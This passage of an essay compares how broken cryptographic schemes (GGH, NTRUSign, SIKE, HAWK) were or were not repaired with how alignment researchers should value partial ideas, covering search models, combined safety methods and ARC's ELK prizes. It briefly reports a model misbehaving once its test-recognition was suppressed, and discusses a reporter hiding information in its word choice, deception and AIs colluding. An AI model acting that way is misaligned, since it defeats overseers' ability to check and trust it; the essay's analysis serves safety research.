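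Cryptographers often learn quickly that they are wrong, because other people can run an attack like Brickell's and see whether it works. But a failure that is easy to find can still go unnoticed for a long time. Lowe's attack takes only six short messages, yet seventeen years passed before anyone published it. Easy testing helped even less with impact penalties. Researchers easily found their failures in tiny gridworlds, but fixing one often created another.

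In alignment, a break may not show up in tests. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* compares this to a software company that pays its developers to reduce the number of error messages, which they can do by letting the program fail silently. The essay argues that training an AI on people's ratings similarly removes the problems people notice and leaves the others. This is an argument by analogy, without measurements, but a related problem appeared in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved only after researchers suppressed its ability to recognise tests.

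A design can also work as intended and still be dangerous. In another of the essay's examples, an AI designs a cheap fusion generator, and nobody thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and its harm became clear only after decades of large-scale use.

Even a warning may be hard to check. In the essay, a medieval lord watches a stranger make gunpowder. One AI tells him that the powder will explode, and another says that the procedure is a ritual for seeing distant places. He knows too little to judge between their arguments, and the obvious experiment is dangerous because it means mixing explosives at home. Debate has the same problem, because a judge can settle an argument only if it reduces to something he understands.

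Goals are also less well defined in alignment than in cryptography. A cryptographer can usually say what an attacker mustn't learn, but in alignment, according to the essay, "figuring out what we want is itself a central problem". Krakovna faced this problem when she tried to penalise side effects without first specifying human values.

### What people could see at the time

Some of these features are visible as soon as a proposal breaks, or earlier. Readers of the 2001 obfuscation paper could see that its definition was exact and did not depend on any construction. People can also ask in advance how they would find out that a proposal had failed, and what finding out would require.

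Researchers may notice a general obstacle early, but they usually can't yet tell how extensive it is. Barnes and Christiano suspected in 2020 that obfuscated arguments were a problem for nearly every question they had studied. Six years later, Li and colleagues proved how much checking such arguments require when human judgement is a black box.

Researchers can easily misjudge which part is at fault, or whether it has a replacement. Knapsack designers kept changing the private list, and only later attacks showed that the disguise was the problem. In 2016 cryptographers knew that the multilinear map was the weak part of their obfuscators, but they didn't learn until 2020 that they could do without one. Lowe's case was unusual because he published the attack and the repair together.

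The value of an attack may take decades to appear. In 1982 nobody could have known that lattice reduction would help set the key sizes of a 2024 encryption standard.

The direction of the repairs is the most useful sign in these cases, but it only becomes visible after at least two repairs. By the end of 2017, for example, obfuscation researchers had reduced the number of hidden values to three, and it was reasonable to expect that somebody would close the gap.

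## Testing those features on other failures

The six features still need to be checked against failures that weren't used to choose them. Two broken schemes from post-quantum cryptography are a good place to start. Researchers repaired one by changing a single step but found no practical repair for the other.

### Signatures that outlined the secret key

A digital signature lets anyone check that a message came from the owner of a key. In 1997 Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Shai Halevi proposed GGH, a signature scheme based on lattices, the regular grids of points that ML-KEM also uses. The owner keeps secret a basis of short, nearly perpendicular vectors and publishes a basis of long, nearly parallel vectors for the same lattice. To sign a message, she turns it into a point and finds a nearby lattice point. Anyone can check her answer, but finding such a lattice point is hard without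 the short basis.

Suppose the secret vectors are (5, 1) and (−1, 4), the public ones are (19, 8) and (33, 15), and the message becomes the point (12, 9). The owner writes this point as about 2.71 times her first vector plus 1.57 times her second. She rounds these numbers to 3 and 2, which gives the lattice point (13, 11) as her signature. A forger who does the same with the public vectors gets (18, 12), which is three times as far from the message as her signature is. The forger does far worse than this in hundreds of dimensions.

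The rounding leaks the key. It changes each number by at most a half, so the step from message to signature, here (1, 2), is always a sum of the two secret vectors, each multiplied by a number between −½ and ½. If we plot these steps for thousands of messages, the dots evenly fill a tilted parallelogram with corners at (2, 2.5), (3, −1.5), (−2, −2.5) and (−3, 1.5). The edge from (−3, 1.5) to (2, 2.5) is the secret vector (5, 1), and the edge from (3, −1.5) to (2, 2.5) is the other, (−1, 4). Anyone who collects enough signatures can therefore work out the secret key from the edges.

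NTRUSign was a more compact version of GGH that a standards group was considering. It worked in 502 dimensions, so nobody could plot the dots. Cryptographers already knew that its signatures leaked information, but an earlier analysis had found no attack that needed fewer than 100 million signatures. The attack in *Learning a Parallelepiped* (Nguyen and Regev, 2006) needed 400 signatures.

They first stretched the cloud of dots until the slanted box became a cube, which takes only ordinary statistics. Then they had to find which way the cube was facing. To do this, they measured how far each dot lay from the centre along a given direction and averaged the fourth powers of these distances. For a square with sides of length 2, the average is 0.2 along a side and about 0.27 along a diagonal. A computer can therefore start with a random direction and keep turning it to lower the average until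 it is parallel to a side. NTRUSign's lattices also have a symmetry that turns every signature into 251 dots, so 400 signatures gave 100,400.

### Two ways to stop the leak

NTRUSign's designers had already suggested a patch called perturbation. The signer first shifts the message using a second secret basis, so that the dots fill the sum of two parallelograms, which in two dimensions is a shape with eight sides. Nguyen and Regev called perturbations the most efficient countermeasures known, though they made signing slower and keys longer. Six years later, Ducas and Nguyen found in *Learning a Zonotope and More* that the original attack could recover these shapes too. They used 8,000 signatures to break a version of NTRUSign protected by one perturbation, and they also broke a 2008 patch that deformed the parallelogram. Both patches made the shape more complicated, but it still depended on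 the secret key.

In 2008 Craig Gentry, Chris Peikert and Vinod Vaikuntanathan replaced the rounding. Their signer picks a lattice point at random, with probabilities following a bell curve centred on the message. For the message (12, 9) and one choice of curve, she would pick (13, 11) about 46% of the time, (14, 7) about 32% of the time, and a more distant point otherwise. The dots now form a round cloud that would look the same with any other basis for the lattice. She still needs the short basis to pick points efficiently, but they proved that her signatures reveal nothing about it. They kept the rest of GGH's design, including the two bases and the test for closeness.

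The signature scheme Falcon combines this sampling with compact lattices like NTRUSign's. According to Perlner's *FIPS 206 Status Update*, the signer also mixes random data into each message before turning it into a point. Without this, she might sign the same point twice with different answers, such as (13, 11) and (14, 7). Their difference, (1, −4), is one of the secret vectors with its signs reversed.

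Peregrine, a later scheme, keeps Falcon's design but replaces the bell-curve sampling with a faster method that has no proof against leaks. *Cryptanalysis of the Peregrine Lattice-Based Signature Scheme* recovers Peregrine's secret key with an adapted version of Nguyen and Regev's attack. This is good evidence that the sampling step, rather than some other difference between Falcon and NTRUSign, stopped the leak.

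NIST chose Falcon for standardisation in 2022 under the name FN-DSA. In May 2026, Massimo, Kampanakis and colleagues still described the standard as forthcoming in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure*, and CIRG didn't include it among NIST's current standards that November. The quantum algorithm that Anthropic published the same day doesn't break Falcon, although Ryan thinks cryptographers should reassess its strength.

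### SIKE and its extra points

SIKE was a way for two people to agree on a secret key, based on a 2011 protocol called SIDH. SIDH uses elliptic curves, whose points can be added together, and isogenies, which are maps from one curve to another that respect this addition. Alice and Bob start from the same public curve. Each follows a secret path of small isogenies and publishes the curve at the end. Cryptographers believe that finding the path between two given curves is hard, even for a quantum computer.

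To reach a shared secret, Alice repeats her path starting from Bob's curve, and Bob repeats his starting from hers. But Alice's directions refer to points on the original curve, so she needs to know where Bob's secret map sends those points. Bob publishes the images of two agreed points along with his curve, and Alice does the same for him. The attack that broke the scheme used this extra information.

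SIKE entered the fourth round of NIST's competition on 5 July 2022, and the attack in Castryck and Decru's *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (2023) appeared before the end of that month. It combines pairs of curves into two-dimensional surfaces. A map from such a surface normally leads to one that can't be split back into two curves. A 1997 theorem by Ernst Kani describes when the result does split, and the published points give an attacker what he needs to check this. The attacker guesses one step of the secret path, computes the corresponding map between surfaces, and checks whether the result splits. If it does, the guess was almost certainly right, and the attacker moves on to the next step.

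In the smallest version of SIKE submitted to NIST, one of the two secret paths has 137 steps with three choices at each. Trying whole paths could take up to 3^137 guesses, but checking one step at a time takes only a few hundred. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, reports that the attack broke this version in under an hour and the largest in about 20 hours. *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, which began as independent work, removed most of the guessing by recovering the secret map directly from a single map between surfaces.

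Jao, who had helped design SIKE, accepted the result in *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (2022), on the day the news reached NIST's mailing list. He mentioned that having users generate a random starting curve might repair the scheme, because the attack seemed to rely on special knowledge about the public one. But he warned that "attacks always get better, never worse", and within weeks Damien Robert had shown how to attack SIDH from any starting curve. Other researchers have since tried disguising the extra points, which requires much larger keys.

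Onuki (2022) pointed out a few days after the break that the attack didn't apply to the underlying problem of finding a path between two curves when nobody publishes extra points. The signature scheme SQIsign, first proposed in 2020, relies on problems of this kind and never publishes such points about its secret, so the attack didn't break it.

The attack on SIKE ended up improving the signature scheme SQIsign. A signer proves she knows the secret by producing a map between two curves, which other people couldn't do. In the original version, she had to write the map as a long series of small steps, which made signing very slow. Newer versions describe the map by what it does to a few points, and the verifier reconstructs it using Kani's theorem, much as an attacker would reconstruct a SIKE key. Here the signer wants people to learn the map, so revealing the points does no harm. The researchers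 behind the direct attack hoped in 2022 that their methods would be fast enough for constructive uses like this.

Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2026) list SQIsign among nine schemes that NIST advanced to the third round of a separate competition for additional signatures. Its main attraction is its small size. In its smallest version, a public key and a signature together take 213 bytes, compared with 1,563 for Falcon. Ladd (2026), in *Use cases for small signatures and keys*, gives the example of Roughtime, a protocol that tells computers the time securely. Roughtime sends very little data and can tolerate slow computation.

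SQIsign borrowed from the attack on SIKE, so it isn't strictly a successor to SIKE. SIKE's own contribution, a key exchange that publishes extra points, looks like a dead end, at least at practical key sizes.

### How the features did

| Feature | GGH and NTRUSign | SIKE |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in a replaceable part | Yes, the rounding | No, the key exchange needs the points |
| Exact goal | Yes | Yes |
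| Obstacle that other proposals share | Yes, Peregrine had it too | Yes, several related schemes also broke |
| Attack is a new tool | Yes | Yes |
| Repairs reduce what people assume | Random sampling did, perturbation didn't | No |
| Failures are cheap to find | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome | Repaired in two years | No practical repair |

Four of the six features are the same in both columns, so they can't explain why the outcomes differ. An exact goal and easy testing may benefit a whole field without helping people tell which of its proposals they can save. As with the knapsack, the power of the attack was a poor guide to whether the broken scheme would recover.

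The other two features do match the outcomes, but it is easy to call a part replaceable after somebody has replaced it. In 2006 a careful reader could see that rounding caused the leak, but the best-known remedy was perturbation, which failed. On the day SIKE was broken, the starting curve looked like the replaceable part. Besides locating the fault, somebody must ask what the faulty part does and whether anything harmless can do it instead. The signer's rounding only had to find a close lattice point, and there are many ways to do that. Alice needed SIKE's extra points to learn how Bob's secret map behaves, and anything that gives her this information also gives an attacker information to use.

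The direction of the repairs was easier to judge at the time. The 2008 repair came with a proof that its signatures were safe, while the perturbed scheme had none, and its defenders could only say that the known attack no longer worked. Someone comparing the two in 2008 would have had good reason to prefer the 2008 repair, even without knowing what would happen in 2012.

### The record of NIST's competitions

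A larger sample would help show whether these cases are typical. NIST accepted 69 submissions to the first round of its post-quantum competition in 2017. In a 2023 study, Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who had contributed to several of them, reported that attackers had broken 33 of the 69, or 48%. Of the submissions still unbroken at the end of the first round, 25% had failed since, as had 36% of those NIST picked for the second round.

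Surprisingly, NIST's choices did worse than the unbroken submissions as a whole. NIST may have favoured efficient schemes with thinner safety margins. But cryptographers also had more reason to attack schemes still in the running than those already eliminated, so the failure rate partly reflects how hard people tried to break the schemes. Bernstein warned that the true rates could be much higher than the known ones.

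These figures are weaker evidence about repair. Teams withdrew five of the 69 submissions during the first round, but a team that stayed in after an attack may have fixed its scheme, made its keys longer or disputed the attack. Bernstein's percentages don't separate these cases. They also include attacks that only push a scheme's smallest version below the required security level, a much less serious failure than SIKE's.

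NIST's later competition for signatures has a similar gap. Encryption Consulting, a security company, reports that 50 teams submitted schemes by June 2023 and that NIST accepted 40. NIST advanced 14 to the second round and nine to the third. A scheme can drop out because it is slow or has large signatures, so these numbers aren't a count of breaks either.

The UOV family of signature schemes in that competition shows why such a count would be worth making. Rainbow, a finalist in the original competition, added a layer of structure to the older UOV scheme to make it more efficient. In 2022 Ward Beullens exploited that layer to break Rainbow's smallest version in a weekend on a laptop. UOV and three schemes built on it are among the nine in the third round. The repair was to remove the added layer and go back to the older idea, and none of the six features describes that kind of repair well.

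To test the features properly, somebody could collect everything written about each broken submission up to the day of the break, hide what happened afterwards, and ask cryptographers to score the features. Comparing the scores with later repairs would show whether the features predict which submissions get repaired. The 33 broken submissions are far more cases than the handful here, but still only enough to detect a strong effect.

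### Repeated failure in grants, start-ups and terrorism

The largest study of this kind follows people and organisations, not ideas. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the dynamics of failure across science, startups and security*, wanted to know what separates those who eventually succeed after repeated failures from those who don't. They used three datasets:

| Field | Attempts | Who made them | What counted as success |
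|---|---|---|---|
| US medical research grants, 1985–2015 | 776,721 applications | 139,091 researchers | Getting the grant |
| Start-ups with venture capital, 1970–2016 | 58,111 companies | 253,579 innovators | A stock market listing or a high-value sale or merger |
| Terrorism, 1970–2017 | 170,350 attacks | 3,178 organisations | Killing at least one person |

In all three fields, the last failure before a success was better on average than the first failure, which wouldn't happen if success were only luck. But not everybody learned steadily, because that would make long runs of failures rare, and they were more common than they would be even by luck alone.

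Yin and colleagues explain both facts with a simple model. An attempt has many components, such as a grant application's budget and its preliminary data, and each has a quality x between 0 and 1. For the next attempt, a person either reuses the best version of a component from the last k attempts or makes a new one of random quality. The chance of making a new one is

p = (1 − x)^α,

where x is the quality of the best remembered version and α measures how reluctant people are to replace good work. With α = 0.6, a component of quality 0.5 gets replaced about 66% of the time, and one of quality 0.95 about 17% of the time. Reusing a component saves time, so people who keep more of their earlier work also try again sooner.

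Whether people keep improving then depends on k, the number of past attempts they remember. If k is below 1/α, they forget good versions before they can build on them, and they stop improving. Above that threshold, they keep getting better and faster. People with almost the same habits can therefore get very different results. With α = 0.6, the threshold is about 1.67, so somebody who remembers only the last attempt stagnates, while somebody who remembers the last two improves. Remembering three is enough to improve at the same long-run rate as remembering all of them.

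The early signal is the time between failures. For those who eventually succeeded, the gaps shrank roughly as n^(−γ), where n counts the failures. For grant applicants, γ averaged about 0.35, which makes the second gap about 22% shorter than the first, and the tenth less than half as long. The gaps showed no such pattern for those who never succeeded, although both groups made about the same number of attempts and their first attempts were about equally good. By the second gap, the difference in timing was statistically clear for grants and start-ups but only suggestive for terrorism.

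Yin and colleagues used only the timing of grant applicants' first three failures to predict whether they would later succeed, with a score close to 0.7. This means that, given one applicant who later succeeded and one who didn't, the prediction ranks them correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is impressive for so little information, and other facts about the applicants could improve it. But it gets about three in ten comparisons wrong, so it would be a poor basis for cutting off anyone's funding.

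The cause is also less clear than the pattern. The unsuccessful group consists of people who had made no further attempt for at least five years, so it includes everyone who gave up. Someone who is losing interest may apply more slowly before stopping, in which case the slow pace would reflect that loss of interest rather than a failure to learn. Yin and colleagues considered a related explanation, that people were hedging by putting effort elsewhere, but thought it unlikely in these professions. They also found that successful grant applicants reused old topics, as the model predicts, but lacked the data to check this for unsuccessful applicants, where it would have been most informative.

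The study gives some support to judging a programme by its direction after two or more attempts, but its measure, the speed of new attempts, wouldn't transfer to alignment proposals. Knapsack designers produced new versions quickly, and three multilinear maps appeared within about two years, so both would have looked promising. A researcher can also win a grant by switching to another topic, which doesn't show whether the old idea was any good. And a signature scheme has to keep withstanding attackers, whereas a grant application only has to win reviewers' approval.

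### Hindsight, and a prediction about HAWK

Everyone who writes about GGH or SIKE now already knows how they turned out. Both became famous partly because something interesting followed, either a good repair or a startling attack. Hundreds of other failed schemes got only a short note showing the break. Some of them may have had all six features and still led nowhere, but a list of well-known cases would leave them out.

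Two cases would also prove little even if nobody had known the outcomes, because a coin toss would get both right a quarter of the time. Both cases come from cryptography, too, so they can't show how a proposal fares without exact goals and easy tests, which most alignment proposals lack.

A prediction made before the outcome is known avoids the problem of hindsight, and one can be made about HAWK, a lattice signature scheme. Ducas, who had broken NTRUSign's perturbation, was one of its designers. Leiden University (2026) quotes him as saying that they wanted to explore "a completely new direction in lattice-based cryptography". HAWK's public key is a disguised description of the simplest lattice, the grid of points with whole-number coordinates. HAWK was one of the nine schemes in NIST's third round when Anthropic announced its attack on 28 July 2026. According to CyberScoop, a human researcher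 and an AI system had found an unexpected symmetry in HAWK's lattice that halves the effective strength of its keys. Encryption Consulting reports that HAWK was out of the competition the next day.

Doubling the key size would restore the lost security, but Anthropic said this would remove much of HAWK's appeal. It would also leave the symmetry in place, so it resembles the knapsack's extra layers more than Falcon's random sampling. The symmetry comes from the structured lattice that makes HAWK compact, and nobody has yet shown that a lattice without it could keep HAWK as compact. HAWK is closer to SIKE on the two features that separated NTRUSign from SIKE, so the prediction is that no version with keys near the original size will remain secure, though the attack may prove useful elsewhere. If a compact version without the symmetry withstood several years of attacks, that would be evidence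 against using these features to make such predictions.

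## How research agendas can value partial ideas

Whether to work on a broken proposal depends on how likely anyone is to repair it, how many resources an attempt would take, how valuable success would be, and what else the researchers could do with their time.

### When a failure story is enough

A commenter asked Christiano how convincing a failure story has to be before he looks for a different algorithm. People had objected early on that amplification would struggle with translation, and Christiano had stayed hopeful about amplification for some time. He answered that his bar is low, because he regards a failure story as plausible until somebody shows that it isn't. He added that there is no clear line between a big change to an algorithm and a new algorithm.

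Turner had objected in a comment that this way of working makes researchers give up simple approaches too early. He thought that designing around one speculative danger after another leaves them in a "tiny and contorted part of solution-space". His example was an AI that gets rewards for approaching diamonds. It might come to value diamonds, or it might come to value the rewards and start manipulating them. A breaker points out the second possibility, and the builder gives up on simple rewards. Turner would rather find out which training conditions lead to which result, and he thought that experiments could already narrow this down.

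*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* replied that a counterexample should only make an approach look less promising, so people can return to it if the alternatives turn out worse. Turner agreed that he was criticising how people use the method more than the method itself. They still disagreed about the experiments. The essay doubted that tests on today's systems reveal much about far more capable ones, and compared them to judging the land beyond a hill from the near side.

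A failure story lowers the chance that an idea will work, and researchers should switch once it makes another idea the better one to try next. To apply this rule, they need a way to rank ideas.

### Which idea to try first

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) describes a searcher with several closed boxes. Each box holds an unknown reward and costs something to open. She can stop at any time and keeps only the best reward she has found. One of Weitzman's applications was research on competing technologies, where a company needs only one to work.

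Suppose an idea costs c to try, works with probability p, and is worth R if it works and nothing if it doesn't. Now imagine that the searcher already has something worth z. If she stops, she gets z. If she tries the idea, she pays c, gets R with probability p, and otherwise falls back on z. The two choices are equally good when

z = −c + pR + (1 − p)z,

which gives

z = R − c/p.

Weitzman called this number the reservation price. He proved that the searcher does best by always trying the idea with the highest reservation price next, and by stopping once she has something worth more than the reservation price of every remaining idea.

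| | Cheap long shot | Expensive near-solution |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, p | 5% | 80% |
| Cost, c | 1 | 30 |
| Payoff, R | 100 | 100 |
| Average gain if it is the only idea, pR − c | 4 | 50 |
| Reservation price, R − c/p | 80 | 62.5 |

She should start with the long shot, although the near-solution is worth far more by itself. Starting with the long shot gives her a 5% chance of saving the 30 units that the near-solution requires, an average saving of 1.5. Starting with the near-solution gives her an 80% chance of saving the 1 unit that the long shot requires, an average saving of 0.8.

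Weitzman's own example has the same surprising result. A company is choosing which of two technologies to develop first. One costs 15 and saves either 100 or 55, with equal chances. The other costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a one-in-five chance of saving 240 but otherwise saves nothing. The first is better by every usual standard, but the company should start with the second. However, that order is worth 56.3 to the company and the reverse 55.9, so a mistake would cost it less than 1%. The formula is a good reason to try cheap long shots early, but the exact order may not be worth much debate.

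The formula also shows how a failure story should affect an idea's priority. An idea with a 25% chance of success, a cost of 5 and a payoff of 100 has a reservation price of 80. If somebody describes a fatal flaw that has an even chance of being real, the chance of success falls to 12.5% and the price to 60. If the best alternative has a price of 70, the researchers should switch to it.

But suppose an experiment that costs 1 can first show whether the flaw is real. Half the time, the researchers will stop after spending 1. On average they spend 3.5 for their 12.5% chance, which raises the price to 100 − 3.5/0.125 = 72, so they should run the experiment before switching. (*Optimal 4-Approximation for the Correlated Pandora's Problem* (2025) describes earlier work showing that a similar ranking is still optimal when people can inspect boxes in stages.) This supports Turner wherever a cheap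 and trustworthy experiment exists. If the result wouldn't carry over to more capable systems, the price stays at 60.

### Lessons, deadlines and false confidence

Weitzman listed many things his model ignores, including deadlines and what one box can reveal about another. He also warned that his rule depends on the model's simplifying assumptions more than people might suppose.

*Approximating Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2021) explains that the rule no longer finds the best strategy when the contents of the boxes are related, because the searcher also has to consider what she could learn from each box about the others. Suppose an expensive idea costs 30 and has an even chance of being worth 100, for an average gain of 20. A small study that costs 2 can't solve anything itself, but it would show whether the expensive idea works. With the study, the researchers pay the 30 only when they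 will succeed, so their average gain rises to 33. Barnes and Christiano's debates about physics problems were useful in this way. They didn't produce a working protocol, but they identified the difficulty that three later protocols had to address.

A deadline can reverse the order, because if there is time for only one attempt, the near-solution in the table is worth 50 and the long shot 4. The problem becomes much harder if each box has its own deadline. *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (Qin, 2026) gives a method guaranteed to achieve, on average, at least half of what the best strategy would, up from a previous guarantee of about a quarter. The lessons of a failure may also arrive too late. Eighteen years passed between the knapsack and Ajtai's function, and many alignment researchers don't expect to have that long.

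The model also assumes that the searcher can see what is in an open box. Wei Dai worried that nearly right ideas would make people feel safe when they weren't. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of failing but looking like a success, and that relying on it would then cost 100. If f is the chance of a false success and H the harm it does, the same reasoning as before gives

z = (pR − fH − c)/(p + f).

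The long shot's score falls from 80 to about 29, while the near-solution's falls only from 62.5 to about 59, so researchers should now try the near-solution first. The long shot's score falls further because two out of every seven apparent successes from long shots would be false, compared with two out of 82 from near-solutions. Long shots are therefore a good choice only if researchers have a very reliable way to check them.

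Nobody can measure these numbers for an alignment proposal, and small errors matter. If the long shot's chance of success is really 2% instead of 5%, its price drops from 80 to 50.

### Methods that fail together

In Weitzman's search model, the searcher keeps only one reward, but developers can use several alignment methods at once. So a partial idea may be worth a lot because it works in cases where the other methods fail.

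In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) calculate that if ten methods each fail 10% of the time, independently, and disaster requires all ten to fail, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion. If the methods all fail in the same situations, it is still 10%. They conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable method that fails in different situations from the others. For example, if one method fails 10% of the time, adding a second that also fails 10% of the time, with half of its failures coinciding with the first's, leaves a 5% chance that both fail. Adding one that fails 30% of the time, but independently, leaves only a 3% chance.

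They then compared seven techniques. Three of them train an AI on feedback from people, on feedback from another AI, or on labels from a weaker AI (called weak-to-strong generalization). Debate and amplification are the fourth and fifth. Representation engineering finds directions in a model's internal state that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and changes them. Scientist AI is a proposal for a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. For each one, Dung and Mai asked whether seven conditions could defeat it:

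| Technique | High cost | Big jumps in ability | Early deception | AIs colluding | Emergent misalignment | Work that is hard to judge | Bad generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | ? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
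| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | ? | No | ? | No | No | No |
| Amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

"High cost" means developers may reject the technique because it is too expensive or reduces performance too much. Emergent misalignment is the finding that training a model on one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in many other ways.

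The three feedback methods, which are the easiest to use, share nearly all their weaknesses, so combining them adds little. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because at least one of the two still works under every condition except bad generalization. Dung and Mai therefore recommend more work on combining them, though nobody has shown that debate can be used in training a leading model.

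The paper describes the judgements in its table as exploratory and uncertain, and some of them are doubtful. The text warns that the AIs working on different parts of a question in amplification might deceive people or collude, but the table has "No" for both deception and collusion. Debate's "No" for deception relies on theorems about honest debaters that hold only for certain kinds of argument. A "Yes" means only that there is some real chance of failure, so nobody can use the table to calculate how likely two methods are to fail together.

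*Towards Hodge-podge Alignment* proposes building such combinations systematically. Its example is an AI that chooses at random from its best 1% of actions, is penalized for side effects, can communicate only through a narrow text channel, and has its internal workings inspected regularly. The essay suggests writing each method as a separate, precisely described piece of code, as cryptographers do with their building blocks, so that people can combine the methods and replace any that break. It leaves open whether such an AI would still be useful enough.

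One commenter objected that the same hard problems defeat most alignment ideas, so combining the ideas wouldn't help much. Another replied that a well-constructed combination should have every guarantee that its parts have. This is true of some combinations in cryptography, such as Signal's PQXDH, where someone who records a conversation has to break both layers of encryption to read it. It is less clearly true of methods that change the same model. Dung and Mai mention the concern that using representation engineering in training may teach a model to deceive more effectively. That could weaken any other safeguard that depends on the model's honesty.

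### Dividing researchers between ideas

The best choice for a whole field can differ from the best choice for each researcher. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that a scientific community may do better if some of its members work on the less promising theory.

Suppose ten researchers can choose between two approaches. Approach A has a 60% chance of being the right one, approach B has a 30% chance, and there is a 10% chance that neither is. Anyone who works on the right approach has a 30% chance of solving the problem. If all ten choose A, the chance that somebody solves it is 58%. If six choose A and four choose B, it is 76%, the highest chance any split can give.

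Ten researchers who each want to back the likelier approach will all choose A. Kitcher's point was that a less noble motive, the desire for credit, can help. Suppose everyone who worked on the successful approach shares the credit equally. With all ten on A, each can expect 5.8% of the credit, and anyone who moves to B alone can expect 9%. Researchers keep moving until eight are on A and two are on B, where the chance of a solution is 72%.

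This requires everyone to know the odds and to recognise a solution, and neither is likely in alignment. Credit may also go to something other than a solution, such as a published paper, and then people will choose what to work on by how easy it is to write papers about it.

In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley found a more radical reason to support unpromising ideas. They evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The usual method keeps the networks whose robots finish closest to the goal. Novelty search, their alternative, ignores the goal and keeps the networks whose robots finish far from where earlier ones did. In the harder of two mazes, novelty search reached the goal in 39 of 40 runs and the usual method in only 3. Some blind alleys end close to the goal, so under the usual method, robots that entered them scored well and their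 descendants stayed there. In the easier maze both methods worked, but novelty search needed roughly 18,000 attempts, compared with 56,000 for the usual method.

The knapsack patches were a little like those blind alleys. Each was close to a working scheme, and people kept starting from the last one. But novelty search had advantages that alignment researchers lack. The robots could make up to 250,000 attempts using almost no compute, and the program could detect at once when one had reached the goal. The maze's outer walls also limited the ways a robot could behave differently. When Lehman and Stanley opened the wall, robots could be novel by wandering off into empty space, and novelty search rarely succeeded. Research ideas have no such boundary, so someone has to judge which new ones are relevant.

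### The charge that alignment researchers choose easy problems

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, believes most of the field has divided its effort badly. His essay *The Field of AI Alignment* compares alignment researchers to a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, because that is where he can see.

Wentworth describes two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to AI governance. Bob spends the same time on debate and produces small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. The field can fill up with people like Bob without anyone making a foolish decision. Wentworth adds that many researchers who notice a hard problem don't know how to approach it, switch to something easier within seconds, and justify the switch afterwards.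 He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc and letting them form a mostly separate community.

Ryan Kidd, who helped run the training programme MATS, called the claims about Alice and Bob massively overconfident. Theoretical objections about the worst case don't rule out methods that work in practice. For example, computer scientists don't expect a fast method for every case of the travelling salesman problem, but there may be one for a restricted class of cases. If researchers had treated debate as unsolvable, he argued, Akbir Khan and colleagues would never have found that debates between more persuasive language models lead to more truthful answers. Kidd hopes that a mixture of imperfect methods will be enough to align AI systems that can then do alignment research themselves. He also wants newcomers to learn the theoretical objections and turn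 them into experiments.

Wentworth assumes that the popular problems are the wrong ones, linking to other essays for the argument, but he concedes that the selection effect he describes would operate even if the easy problems were the right ones. A later reviewer of the essay thought that much of what he criticises is a sensible preference for problems people can make progress on. Another reviewer found the essay insightful but thought that people with good research taste can also do great work by following their curiosity.

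In Weitzman's terms, Wentworth and Kidd disagree mainly about R, the payoff. Both accept that Bob is likely to get results. Wentworth thinks those results are worth almost nothing for a superintelligent system, in which case no chance of success is high enough to justify the effort. Kidd thinks the results have value as part of a mixture. That value depends on the parts of the mixture failing in different situations.

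Debate only partly supports Wentworth's argument. Theorists have worked directly on its hardest known problem, and in October 2026 Li and colleagues proved how much checking debate requires when human judgement is a black box. But their proof also shows that the hardest part remains. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes the alignment researcher Jan Leike as saying that people were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models weren't really superhuman yet. Good results from a mixture of methods on such models would therefore be weak evidence against Wentworth.

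### Prizes and grants

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest that paid for partial ideas. Contestants had to propose a way to train a reporter that honestly answers questions about what another AI knows. According to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, any proposal that survived all the published counterexamples would win $5,000, even if ARC could immediately think of a new one. A proposal that ARC hadn't considered could win $50,000 if it seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break. People could also win by finding new counterexamples. Once ARC had published a counterexample, all later entries had to address it.

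The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that 25 people submitted 30 proposals in the first round, and that eight of them shared $70,000. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. An earlier, more general prize, described by Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano in *From Announcement*, attracted just over 40 entries and paid $15,000 to six winners.

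Some entries rewarded the reporter for giving answers that another AI found useful, but a dishonest reporter could help that AI by hiding information in its choice of words. ARC considered this an obvious flaw, so entries that didn't address it got only an honourable mention. Other entries restricted the possible answers and required them to be consistent. To break these, ARC had to imagine the reporter hiding information in its answers about things nobody could check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. ARC counted this as a substantial extra assumption, and these entries won prizes.

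Several contestants hoped to recognise a human simulator by how easily somebody could turn it into a predictor of human behaviour. ARC's counterexample was that training might produce an obfuscated simulator, which nobody could adapt to another task. As an extreme illustration, ARC gave indistinguishability obfuscation, an idea from cryptography.

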